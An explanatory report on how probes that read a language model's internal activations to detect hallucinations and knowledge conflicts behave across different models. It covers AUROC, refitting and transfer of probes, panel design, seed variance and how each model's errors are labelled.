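# How the choice of base model affects probes for hallucination and knowledge conflict

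## What a probe measures and what it means for a result to hold across models

Large language models write false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. One way to detect them is with a probe, a small classifier that takes some of the numbers the model computes while it answers and returns a probability, such as the probability that the answer is false. Running a probe adds almost no computation to running the model.

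A probe works on the internal activations of one particular model. Most published results come from one model or a handful, usually open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with up to about 8 billion parameters. If a probe on Meta's Llama-3-8B separates hallucinated answers from correct ones, what can someone conclude about Mistral-7B, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, or a commercial model whose internals only the company can see? Researchers often answer that the result generalises across models, but they use that phrase for at least four different claims, and some of these can be true when others are false.

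### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, each containing two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately.

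Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, write the update as a sum. Without the normalisation steps it comes to

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. An activation is a vector of this kind, at one layer and for one token. Most hallucination probes use h.

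### The probe

The usual probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. w·h is the sum of each entry of h times its weight. The sigmoid converts the total, w·h + b, to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88.

For Llama-3.1-8B, w and b together contain 4,097 numbers. The researcher trains them on labelled activations so that p is high for hallucinations and low for correct answers, while the model's own 8 billion parameters stay frozen. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes of this kind, but also "LoRA probes", which add small trainable matrices inside the model, so training changes the activations as well as the classifier.

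A high score means that a linear function of h predicts the label, but not that the model uses the information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists this limit among several reasons why a probe score has no fixed meaning on its own. One way to check for use is steering, in which the experimenter adds the probe's direction to the residual stream, or removes it, and observes how the output changes. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried six steering strengths on each of seven models, and none corrected a single wrong answer. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that removing the direction from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved its choices on a multiple-choice truthfulness test, while strengthening it made them worse. These results are less contradictory than they seem, because choosing among printed options is easier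 than producing a fact, and steering cannot supply a fact that the model never stored.

### A short history

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes on image classifiers, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) recount in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Language researchers then used probes to look for linguistic properties, and Belinkov (2021) reviewed that work and its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. Later work probed for truthfulness. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels, using only the constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels and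 a small neural network in place of logistic regression. They trained it on true and false sentences from all but one of their topics, tested it on the remaining one, and reached 71% to 83% average accuracy depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon showed that such probes could fail even on simple negated sentences.

### Hallucination and knowledge conflict

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. The first is a factual error, such as giving the wrong year for a painter's birth. Obeso and colleagues study this kind, using web search to check names, dates and citations. They label an item as hallucinated if the search doesn't support it or is inconclusive.

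In the other kind of hallucination, the answer goes beyond a source that the model was supposed to follow. For example, a user asks for a summary of a meeting's minutes, and the summary gives a finishing time that isn't in them. This counts as a hallucination even if the meeting did end then. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses this definition and marks a response as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the supplied text.

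A knowledge conflict is a property of the input. It arises when the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can recall from its weights without the prompt. Suppose a model has learned from old web pages that a museum closes on Mondays, and a visitor pastes in this year's leaflet, which lists Monday as an opening day. There is a conflict but no error yet, because the model has not answered. The two definitions of hallucination may disagree about whichever answer it gives. If the leaflet has a misprint and the model answers "closed on Mondays", the answer is true but unsupported by the source.

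A probe for conflict and a probe for hallucination measure different things, and a passage that conflicts with one model's memorised answer may not conflict with another's. Zhao and colleagues handle this by first asking the model each question with no evidence in the prompt, to record its memorised answer, and then supplying a passage that contradicts that answer.

### Two meanings of "base model"

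"Base model" can mean two things. Azaria and Mitchell use "LLM base model" for the model that supplies the activations, and write that accuracy depends on it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "base" for a pretrained model that has not been tuned to follow instructions. A sentence like "we tested three base models" could have either meaning, and readers can tell which only from the model names. "Probed model" is a clearer name for the first kind, and "pretrained-only model" for the second. The question in this report is how the choice of probed model affects a probe, and one way probed models can differ is in whether they are pretrained-only.

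### Reading an AUROC

Nearly every study scores its probes by AUROC, sometimes shortened to AUC. Bajwa and Poesio define it as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, a probe might give three hallucinations scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers scores of 0.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer. The 0.9 is higher than both correct answers' scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than only the 0.3. The hallucination scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

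AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.67, though a rule that flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing. A detector with a higher AUROC can therefore do worse at a fixed threshold. The best probe of Rathmayr and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.864 for a rival detector that marks unsupported passages in the text. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the rival has the higher F1, a measure that combines missed hallucinations and false alarms, at 0.792 against 0.763. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can also miss many hallucinations. The strongest detector that Obeso and colleagues built for long answers has an AUROC of about 0.90, and it catches about 72% of the hallucinated items when it is allowed false alarms on 10% of the sound ones.

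### Four claims under one name

Here, A is the model that already has a probe, and B is the other model. The four claims differ in where the probe's weights come from and which model's activations it scores.

| Claim | Source of the weights w and b | Activations at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting works | New fit on B | B's, on B's answers |
| The pattern recurs | Separate fits on A and on B | Each model's own |
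| The probe transfers | A's probe, unchanged | B's, on B's answers |
| A's probe checks B's text | A's probe, unchanged | A's, while it processes B's finished text |

A result on Llama-3-8B alone establishes none of the four, though it is a decent reason to try refitting the probe on another model.

The claim that a probe can be refitted on B is the easiest to test and the best supported. The researcher collects activations and labelled answers from B, fits a new w and b by the same recipe, and scores them on held-out answers. Lee and colleagues did this for 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC rose from 0.86–0.91 for the smallest models to nearly 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. Roy and colleagues refitted one recipe on seven models from 117 million to 7 billion parameters and got between 0.583 and 0.726. Their results did not rise steadily with model size, and Pythia-1.4B did better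 than Pythia-6.9B.

Probes on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.943 in a small experiment by Lee and colleagues and 0.671 in the study by Roy and colleagues. This gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst models within either study. The two studies differ mainly in their data. Lee and colleagues ran the model over ready-made factual and hallucinated texts, whereas Roy and colleagues used the model's own answers to trivia questions. When Lee and colleagues took the direction that separates their ready-made texts and applied it to answers the model had written itself, it scored 0.477, which is chance level. A new direction fitted to those answers might still have worked. But so far, the finding that the method works on 25 models covers only how models process supplied text.

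Even if refitting succeeds, a regularity found in A, such as the depth at which the probe works best, may not turn up in B. Testing this requires probing every layer of several models and comparing the results on a common scale, usually relative depth (the layer's index divided by the number of layers). Lee and colleagues found the best layer at 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen, or relative depths of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.64. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) places the best band in the second half of the network for the same three families, yet it also puts Llama's peak on one dataset near layer 14 of 32, just short of halfway. For knowledge conflict, Zhao and colleagues saw the signal in Llama3-8B climb from about layer 8 to a peak at layer 14, with the same trend in Llama2-7B. These studies repeatedly find the best layer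 somewhere around the middle, but any more precise generalization looks doubtful.

Even when a probe is successfully refitted to another model, the pattern of its results may not carry over. In two of the seven models Roy and colleagues tested, the probe did significantly better just before the first word of the answer than a few tokens into it. In Pythia-6.9B, a refitted probe still scored above chance, at 0.660, but did not show this pattern.

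Probe transfer is a much stronger claim. Here w and b are trained on A and applied unchanged to B's activations, where they must separate B's errors from its correct answers. The test also needs a probe trained on B, because otherwise a failure could mean that B's activations hold no signal. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The probes scored at chance, since independently trained models represent information along different axes in their residual streams. The two models' best layers are close together in the sweep by Lee and colleagues, so having the best layer at a similar depth evidently does not mean that the same probe weights will work.

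Researchers therefore translate activations before moving a probe between models. Bakker and Louizos describe every activation by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps one model's activations into the other's space before applying a hallucination probe. Success then depends on both the probe and the translation. This often works, but the exceptions show most clearly why training a new probe on each model is no evidence that a probe transfers. When the task was to predict whether a maths solution would turn out correct, a probe trained on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B found a signal and scored about 0.785, but a translated probe from another model missed it and scored 0.524.

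Transfer also depends on how closely the models are related. Du and colleagues found nearly the same truthfulness direction in a pretrained-only model and its instruction-tuned version, which is the easiest case for transfer. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) studied two unrelated models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and compared one model's own probe with a probe imported from the other. The two probes' truthfulness scores correlated at 0.10, and at 0.31 after alignment.

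To test the last claim, B, the generator, writes an answer, A, the observer, processes the finished text, and A's probe scores A's activations. B's activations are not used. The test needs labelled text from several generators, preferably including some whose text was not used to train the probe. Rathmayr and colleagues ran one probe over six generators and estimated that leaving a generator out of training lowered AUROC by about 0.02. They write that they know of no earlier probe on a separate model, but *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already used Google's Gemma-2-9B as an observer to detect sentences that a document does not support. Obeso and colleagues tested the same arrangement with five models and called it cross-model generalisation. Scores on another model's text were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text, though these were LoRA probes, not plain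 linear ones.

Those small losses don't show that probes transfer between models, because each probe stayed on the model it was trained on and only the text changed. An observer also needs text to read, while a probe on B itself can raise a flag before B writes anything. Whether B's activations would support such a flag is a separate question, which outsiders cannot test if B is a closed model.

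## Choosing the models to compare

Researchers often choose models that fit on one graphics card. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* is typical. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are all instruction-tuned, have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and run in a compressed 4-bit form on consumer hardware. It is encouraging if a probe works on all three. But if it works better on Qwen than on Llama, researchers can't tell why, because the two models have different developers, training data and architectures.

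### What varies between models

Models with similar parameter counts can differ in depth and width, both of which affect a probe. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B are nearly the same size, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers, while Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers and activations of 2,048. A probe on wider activations has more weights to fit from the same labelled answers. A deeper model has more layers to try, which raises the chance that one of them scores well by luck.

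A model family is a set of models from one developer, usually in several sizes, with similar designs and training data. Switching families changes the training data and the tokenizer, and usually the architecture. In Pythia, for example, the attention and MLP blocks in each layer take the same vector as input, whereas in Qwen2.5 the MLP block takes the vector after attention has updated it. Some of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

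Models also differ in training stage. A developer may release the pretrained-only model, an instruction-tuned version of it, or a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

The small models researchers use tend to be old and only pretrained, while the larger ones tend to be recent and tuned. Comparing a few models chosen for convenience can therefore show that probe scores vary, but not whether size, age or tuning is responsible.

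### Seven models on the same 500 questions

In the seven-model study by Roy and colleagues, each model answered 500 questions from the TriviaQA dataset, always choosing its most probable next token. The researchers recorded activations just before the answer and over its first few tokens, compressed each one to between 97 and 184 numbers, and fitted logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. For comparison, they computed a confidence score, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its answer tokens, adjusted for length. This score requires no training or access to activations.

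| Model | Parameters | Answers correct | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Probe minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
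| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

Confidence beats the probe in the five largest models. The gap for Pythia-6.9B is 0.157 in the paper's abstract but 0.101 when calculated from the scores in its results table. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap is 0.087 in the text and 0.081 from the table. The figures from the table are safer because anyone can recompute them.

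The four Pythia models come closest here to isolating the effect of size, because EleutherAI trained the whole family on the same data. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.066 from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, but this may be partly noise. With 500 questions and these shares of right and wrong answers, the standard formula gives a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03 for an AUROC near 0.7, so the drop is about two standard errors. The confidence score rose slightly between the same two models, so the larger model's errors had not become harder to detect in general. Pythia-6.9B's activations are twice as wide, and about 400 training answers per fold may be too few for them, although the compression step should reduce that problem.

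In Roy and colleagues' comparison of seven models, the smallest, GPT-2 Small, has a higher probe score than either of the 7B models. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that models below about 400 million parameters contain no reliable signal. Pythia-160M did do badly, but it got only 48 questions right, so each test fold has only about ten correct answers.

Nor does one family come out ahead. GPT-2 Small beats the similarly sized Pythia-160M by 0.094, while GPT-2 XL trails Pythia-1.4B by 0.021.

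The two largest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, have nearly equal scores, but this doesn't show that instruction tuning makes no difference. Only Qwen2.5-7B is instruction-tuned, and the models also differ in training data and architecture, so a gain from one difference could cancel a loss from another. Roy and colleagues make the same point about a different contrast between these two models, and they name the comparison that would settle the question: a model such as Llama-3-8B with and without its instruction tuning.

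### When size and tuning change together

A larger panel can have the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model read correct and incorrect answers that people had written for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the three GPT-2 models scored between 0.80 and 0.84, and probes on the other eight models scored between 0.91 and 0.97.

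That could be an effect of size or of instruction tuning, because every model below 1 billion parameters in this panel is pretrained-only and every model from 1 billion up is instruction-tuned. Cho and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. Among the eight tuned models, size makes little difference. Llama-3.2-3B has the highest AUROC, 0.97, ahead of Qwen2.5-14B at 0.95 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.92. The paper states that AUROC rises with scale within a family, but the Llama models go from 0.93 to 0.97 and then down to 0.92 as they grow. Its Qwen example is a rise of 0.01 between two different generations.

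The confounding of model size with tuning matters most for a practical result in the same paper. Probes fitted on TruthfulQA alone did poorly on three other datasets, scoring between 0.39 and 0.66. When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets together and tested on one they had left out, the five tuned models in this test scored 0.73 to 0.91, but the GPT-2 models scored no higher than 0.56. We can't tell from the 11 models whether GPT-2 did poorly because it is small or because it wasn't tuned, so we don't know whether training on several datasets should work for a pretrained-only model with 8 billion parameters.

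Some findings held in every model tested. In all 11, the probe did best when the researchers reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions, and got worse with more. In the nine models where they tried it, a rule that only compares an activation's distance from the average for correct answers with its distance from the average for incorrect ones scored within 0.02 of the trained probe.

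Like Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small scored quite differently in the two studies, with 0.80 for Cho and colleagues and 0.677 for Roy and colleagues. The gap between probes and confidence scores also varies. On TruthfulQA, asking the model whether an answer is true scored only 0.44 to 0.64 in four models, far below the probes. On three ordinary datasets, this method scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about level with the activation-based detector. TruthfulQA contains questions that models get confidently wrong, so a confidence score is unlikely to work well there.

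### Twelve models and two pathways

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose models from a wider range of training stages. They used six pretrained-only, four instruction-tuned and two reasoning models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To find out where a probe's information comes from, they cut the attention links from the key words of the question to everything after them, then checked whether the probe's prediction for each answer changed. If it changed, they called the case question-anchored. If it didn't, the probe was relying on the answer's own wording, and they called the case answer-anchored.

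Sorting cases this way will always produce two groups, so the follow-up tests are stronger evidence than the sorting itself. Luo and colleagues replaced each question's key words with those of another question and, in a separate test, removed the question. Both changes moved the probe's output far more in the question-anchored group. Answers in that group were also more often correct and tended to concern better-known people and things. Luo and colleagues report the same split across all the model types and four question-answering datasets.

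They also give detection scores for two of the pretrained-only models. An ordinary probe scored between 0.70 and 0.89 on Llama-3-8B, depending on the dataset, and between 0.74 and 0.87 on Mistral-7B. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.042 on any one dataset. A pair of probes, one for each pathway, scored 0.018 to 0.044 higher than the ordinary probe in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

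The ordinary probe also beat the confidence measures in all eight combinations, including on TriviaQA, where Roy and colleagues found the opposite. Luo and colleagues read the activation at the words that contain the answer, which may explain part of the disagreement. Whether probes beat confidence measures evidently depends on more than the model.

The panel's 12 models come from only three families: six are Llamas, four are Mistrals and two are Qwens. The two Qwens are also the only reasoning models, so anything unusual about their results could be due to either reasoning or the model family. However, the panel does include four matched pairs, each made up of a pretrained-only model and its instruction-tuned version.

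### How far a unanimous result reaches

Suppose an effect exists in a share p of all models. A researcher draws k models at random and finds the effect in every one. The probability of that is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. If p were so low that p^k fell below 0.05, the unanimous result would have been a surprise. The lowest share that the result leaves standing, at 95% confidence, is therefore the solution of p^k = 0.05:

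p = 0.05^(1/k)

If a probe works on Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the lower bound on the share of models where it works is 37%, so it could still fail on most models. The bound is 65% for seven successes out of seven and 78% for twelve out of twelve, and it takes 29 models without a failure to reach 90%. One failure among seven models lowers the bound from 65% to 48%. Roy and colleagues found that confidence beat the probe in five of the seven models they tested, which gives a bound of 34% for that finding.

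k is the number of models tested for a particular claim, so it can vary within a paper. Cho and colleagues use 11 models for their main detection scores, eight for transfer between datasets and four for the comparison with output-based scores on TruthfulQA. Adding datasets doesn't increase k. Testing three models on four datasets gives better estimates for those three models but no new information about a fourth.

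The formula also assumes independent draws, and siblings in a family are not independent. An instruction-tuned model starts from the weights of its pretrained-only version, so once an effect has turned up in one, finding it in the other is no great surprise. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in clusters. If each family contributes m models, and r is the correlation between results within a family, then k models are worth about

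k / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Take 12 models in three families of four. With r = 0 they count as 12. With r = 0.5 they count as 4.8, and the bound drops from 78% to 54%. With r = 1 they count as three, and the bound is back at 37%. None of these studies estimates r, so the honest range for a panel like that of Luo and colleagues is wide.

Researchers choose popular open-weight models that their hardware can run rather than sampling models at random, so even a high bound applies only to models of that kind.

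### What changes when only the seed changes

Some of the difference between two models is due to chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training text. To see how much the seed matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size.

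Overall accuracy barely changed between seeds, but answers to individual questions varied. On two multiple-choice science tests, agreement between runs of the same size settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels for a hallucination probe come from the model's own mistakes, so two runs with equal accuracy produce different training data because they get different questions wrong.

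Van der Wal and colleagues found that probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and named entities, scored about the same across seeds. That is mildly reassuring, but they did not probe for hallucination. Two of their ten runs at 410 million parameters also had sudden jumps in training error and ended with clearly lower accuracy. Someone who had only one of those two runs would be misled about what a model of that size can do.

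Measuring how much a hallucination probe's AUROC varies with the model's training seed would take little compute. Two of the models that Roy and colleagues used, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, now each have nine other public versions trained with different seeds, and the whole seven-model experiment took about 0.9 hours on one graphics card. Until someone does this, a gap of 0.02 between two models, such as that between GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, shouldn't count as a difference between families. The check is harder for the 7B models that most probe studies use. Another group has trained ten Llama-2-7B models with different seeds, but had not released them when *PolyPythias* appeared.

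Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, had earlier done the same for BERT, a 2018 model that processes text but does not write answers. They distinguish a finding about one trained model from a finding about the procedure that produced it. All 25 of their runs scored lower than the original BERT on a test of recognising paraphrased questions and higher on a reading-comprehension test, although small differences in the training setup may partly explain this.

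Their statistical method carries over to probes better than their numbers do. It repeatedly redraws the seeds and test questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time to measure how much it varies. They prove that the method works for scores that are simple averages over questions, such as accuracy, but only conjecture that it works for AUROC.

### Probes on models from 2026

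Most of the models so far date from 2025 or earlier. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, including one newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Each model answered questions from seven datasets, and the researchers compared 19 kinds of input to a probe. Plain activations and simple summaries of attention were among the best inputs for all five models. Many of the follow-up tests used only one or two models, including a test of prompts that ask for reasoning before the answer. Srey and colleagues conclude that the effect of these prompts on the probe depends on the model.

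*SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Ant Group, covers the widest set of models. The team trained probes on 29 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 753 billion parameters, many of them released in 2026. Their probe is more complex than logistic regression. It combines activations from three layers through a small attention block and has 2 to 12 million parameters. Averaged over six hallucination datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.748 for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 0.817 for GLM-5.3, which is tied for the largest model.

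Within the Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 0.748 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.795 at 9 billion, then varied irregularly, with 0.797 at 27 billion, 0.812 at 35 billion, 0.781 at 122 billion and 0.812 at 397 billion. The three largest are mixture-of-experts models, so architecture changes along with size from 35 billion parameters up. Size predicts the score poorly across families. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.758, slightly below Qwen3-0.6B. Scores depended far more on the dataset than on the model, since every model scored above 0.94 on one dataset and below 0.66 on another.

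These scores all come from texts that the probed model did not write, which probably helps to explain why the models score so similarly. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found a spread of only 2.3 points among seven observer models. Cui and colleagues tested probes on models' own answers, but for only two models, both from Ant Group's Ling-3.0 series. Averaged over seven datasets, the model with 7.9 billion parameters scored 0.679 and the one with 124 billion scored 0.727, which they present as a benefit of a stronger model. But the larger model did worse on three of the datasets, and most of the average gain comes from one reading-comprehension set. Without that set, the gain shrinks from 0.049 to 0.013.

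For the largest open-weight models, there is good evidence that a probe can detect errors in supplied text, but very little evidence on whether it can detect errors in the models' own answers. There is even less evidence for the strongest current models, which are closed. Extrapolating to them is risky because they make fewer mistakes. The models that Roy and colleagues tested got between 36% and 90% of the questions wrong. A model that got 5% wrong would make only 25 errors in 500 questions, and the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 would grow to about 0.06. The remaining mistakes may also differ in kind, with fewer gaps in knowledge and more confident misconceptions, and nobody can tell from a trend among weaker models whether a probe would catch those.

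### A panel that can separate the causes

Because sibling models have so much in common, they are weak evidence that an effect is widespread, but researchers need them to find its cause. A defensible panel therefore combines three comparisons. The panel below needs 12 models, since some are used in two comparisons.

| What varies | Models | What still changes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Qwen3.5 at 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B | Depth, width and the number of errors |
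| Family | Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | Training data, architecture and, to a small degree, size |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each with and without it | The prompt format that each version expects |

The size comparison stops at 27 billion parameters because the larger Qwen3.5 models have a different architecture. All the models should answer the same questions, and the researcher should fix the recipe before seeing any scores. Adding the ten runs of Pythia-410M would show how much the score varies when only the seed changes, although the variation may be different for larger models.

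For tuning, the right quantity is the difference within each pair, and not the difference between the average tuned model and the average untuned one. Sellam and colleagues recommend the same for any change that starts from an existing model. The variance of a difference between two scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and two versions of one model share a seed, a family and most of their training data, so the covariance is probably large and the difference correspondingly precise. Comparing tuned Qwens with untuned Pythias forfeits that advantage.

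This panel has only four families, so if an effect appears in all 12 models, the lower bound on the share of models that have it is between 47% and 78%. If the main claim is that a probe works on most models, extra budget is better spent on new families than on more sizes of Qwen. If the budget covers only four models, two matched pairs from different families are more useful than four unrelated models because they show whether tuning has the same effect in both families, though they can't show the effect of size.

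## Labelling each model's own errors

A probe learns from labelled answers, usually written by the model being probed. Changing the model therefore changes the dataset as well as the activations, even if the questions stay the same. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) gave three models the same 4,000 training questions from TriviaQA. After filtering, 996 wrong answers remained for Llama-3.1-8B, 705 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 343 for Llama-3.3-70B. The 70B model's answers averaged about 25 tokens, compared with 9 for the 8B model and 6 for Mistral.

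If a probe then scores higher on one of these models, the cause could be the activations, but it could also be the kind or number of mistakes the model makes, or how the researchers labelled them.

### From answer to label

Usually the model answers each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, and a program compares its answer with a reference answer. Roy and colleagues convert both to lower case, remove punctuation and articles, and count the answer as correct only if the two then match exactly.

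How well exact matching works depends on how the model phrases its answers. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared automatic labelling methods with human labels and found that exact matching was among the worst for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. This is probably because instruction-tuned models tend to reply in sentences, which don't match a two-word reference even when they contain it. Some of the errors that Roy and colleagues recorded for Qwen2.5-7B, their only tuned model, may therefore have been correct but longer answers.

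Many researchers therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether answers that fail to match are right. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) used a judge only when a program couldn't extract the chosen letter from a reply to a multiple-choice question. That happened for 74% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies, 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 97% of Mistral-7B's. So the same procedure labelled about a quarter of Qwen's answers without a judge, but only 3% of Mistral's. In a check of 100 answers, two judges disagreed on 13.

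Some replies are neither right nor wrong because the model declines to answer. *Grad Detect* (2026) puts these in a third class and leaves them out of the hallucination task. That is sensible for one model, but it complicates comparisons between models, because a model that declines when unsure has many of its hardest questions removed from the dataset, while a model that always guesses keeps them.

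### Not knowing, and erring despite knowing

A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, or despite having stored it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of error HK− and the second HK+. Its procedure, WACK (Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge), separates the two for each model.

They took 30,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, and kept those with short answers. The models were the pretrained-only versions of Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model saw three sample questions with answers and then answered every question six times, once with its most probable tokens and five times with some randomness, stopping after five tokens. If all six answers contained the reference, the model counted as knowing the fact.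 If none did, the error was HK−. The researchers set aside the 3% to 5% of questions in between. (Labels for knowledge conflict need a similar step.)

For the questions a model knew, Simhi and colleagues changed the prompt and asked again, and a wrong answer now counted as HK+. They tried four changes:

- an instruction to be accurate and factual
- a request for help in the voice of some invented person
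- a story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test
- three sample questions with wrong answers, which they call snowballing

The models now answered between 4% and 24% of known questions incorrectly. Snowballing caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be accurate led to errors on 4% to 12%. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox under that instruction.

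The sorting is fairly stable. When Simhi and colleagues varied the sampling settings, the labels agreed on 92% to 94% of questions on average. A more serious concern is that six failures may not show that the model lacks the knowledge. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests knowledge separately, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the correct and wrong answers, rather than treating a repeated error as evidence of wrong knowledge.

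Some evidence supports the split between HK+ and HK− errors. In *HACK*, a successor paper, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) steered the same three models towards truthful answers. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors but only 5% to 7% of HK− errors, as expected if the models had stored the facts only for the HK+ errors. They also checked by hand 40 answers that exact matching had marked as hallucinations, and only one was correct. Exact matching works much better for five-token answers than for full sentences.

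Recent models make HK+ errors too. In one setting of *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 182 of 2,925 questions about scientists incorrectly. In 66 of those cases, it correctly stated the two underlying facts when asked about them separately.

A single "hallucination" label covers both kinds of error, and their proportions vary by model. Under snowballing on TriviaQA, HK+ made up 19% of Llama's errors and 27% of Mistral's. If a probe detects one kind more accurately than the other, its scores on the two models will differ for that reason alone.

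### How far the errors overlap

Each of the three models knew about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions, but the sets differed. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between models with Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For known questions, it was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. For HK+ errors, counting only questions that both models knew, it was between 0.1 and 0.36. *HACK* used realistic prompts instead of snowballing, and the overlap was 0.09 to 0.16.

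That is low but above chance, since two models that each failed on a random 5% of the questions would have an overlap of about 0.03.

Differences between models explain only part of the mismatch. In *HACK*, the same model's errors under two different prompts had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.47, so more than half of the errors appeared under only one prompt. Even so, a probe trained on one prompt setting and tested on another lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. A probe can evidently work on a quite different set of errors, so a low overlap between models is weak evidence that each model needs its own labels.

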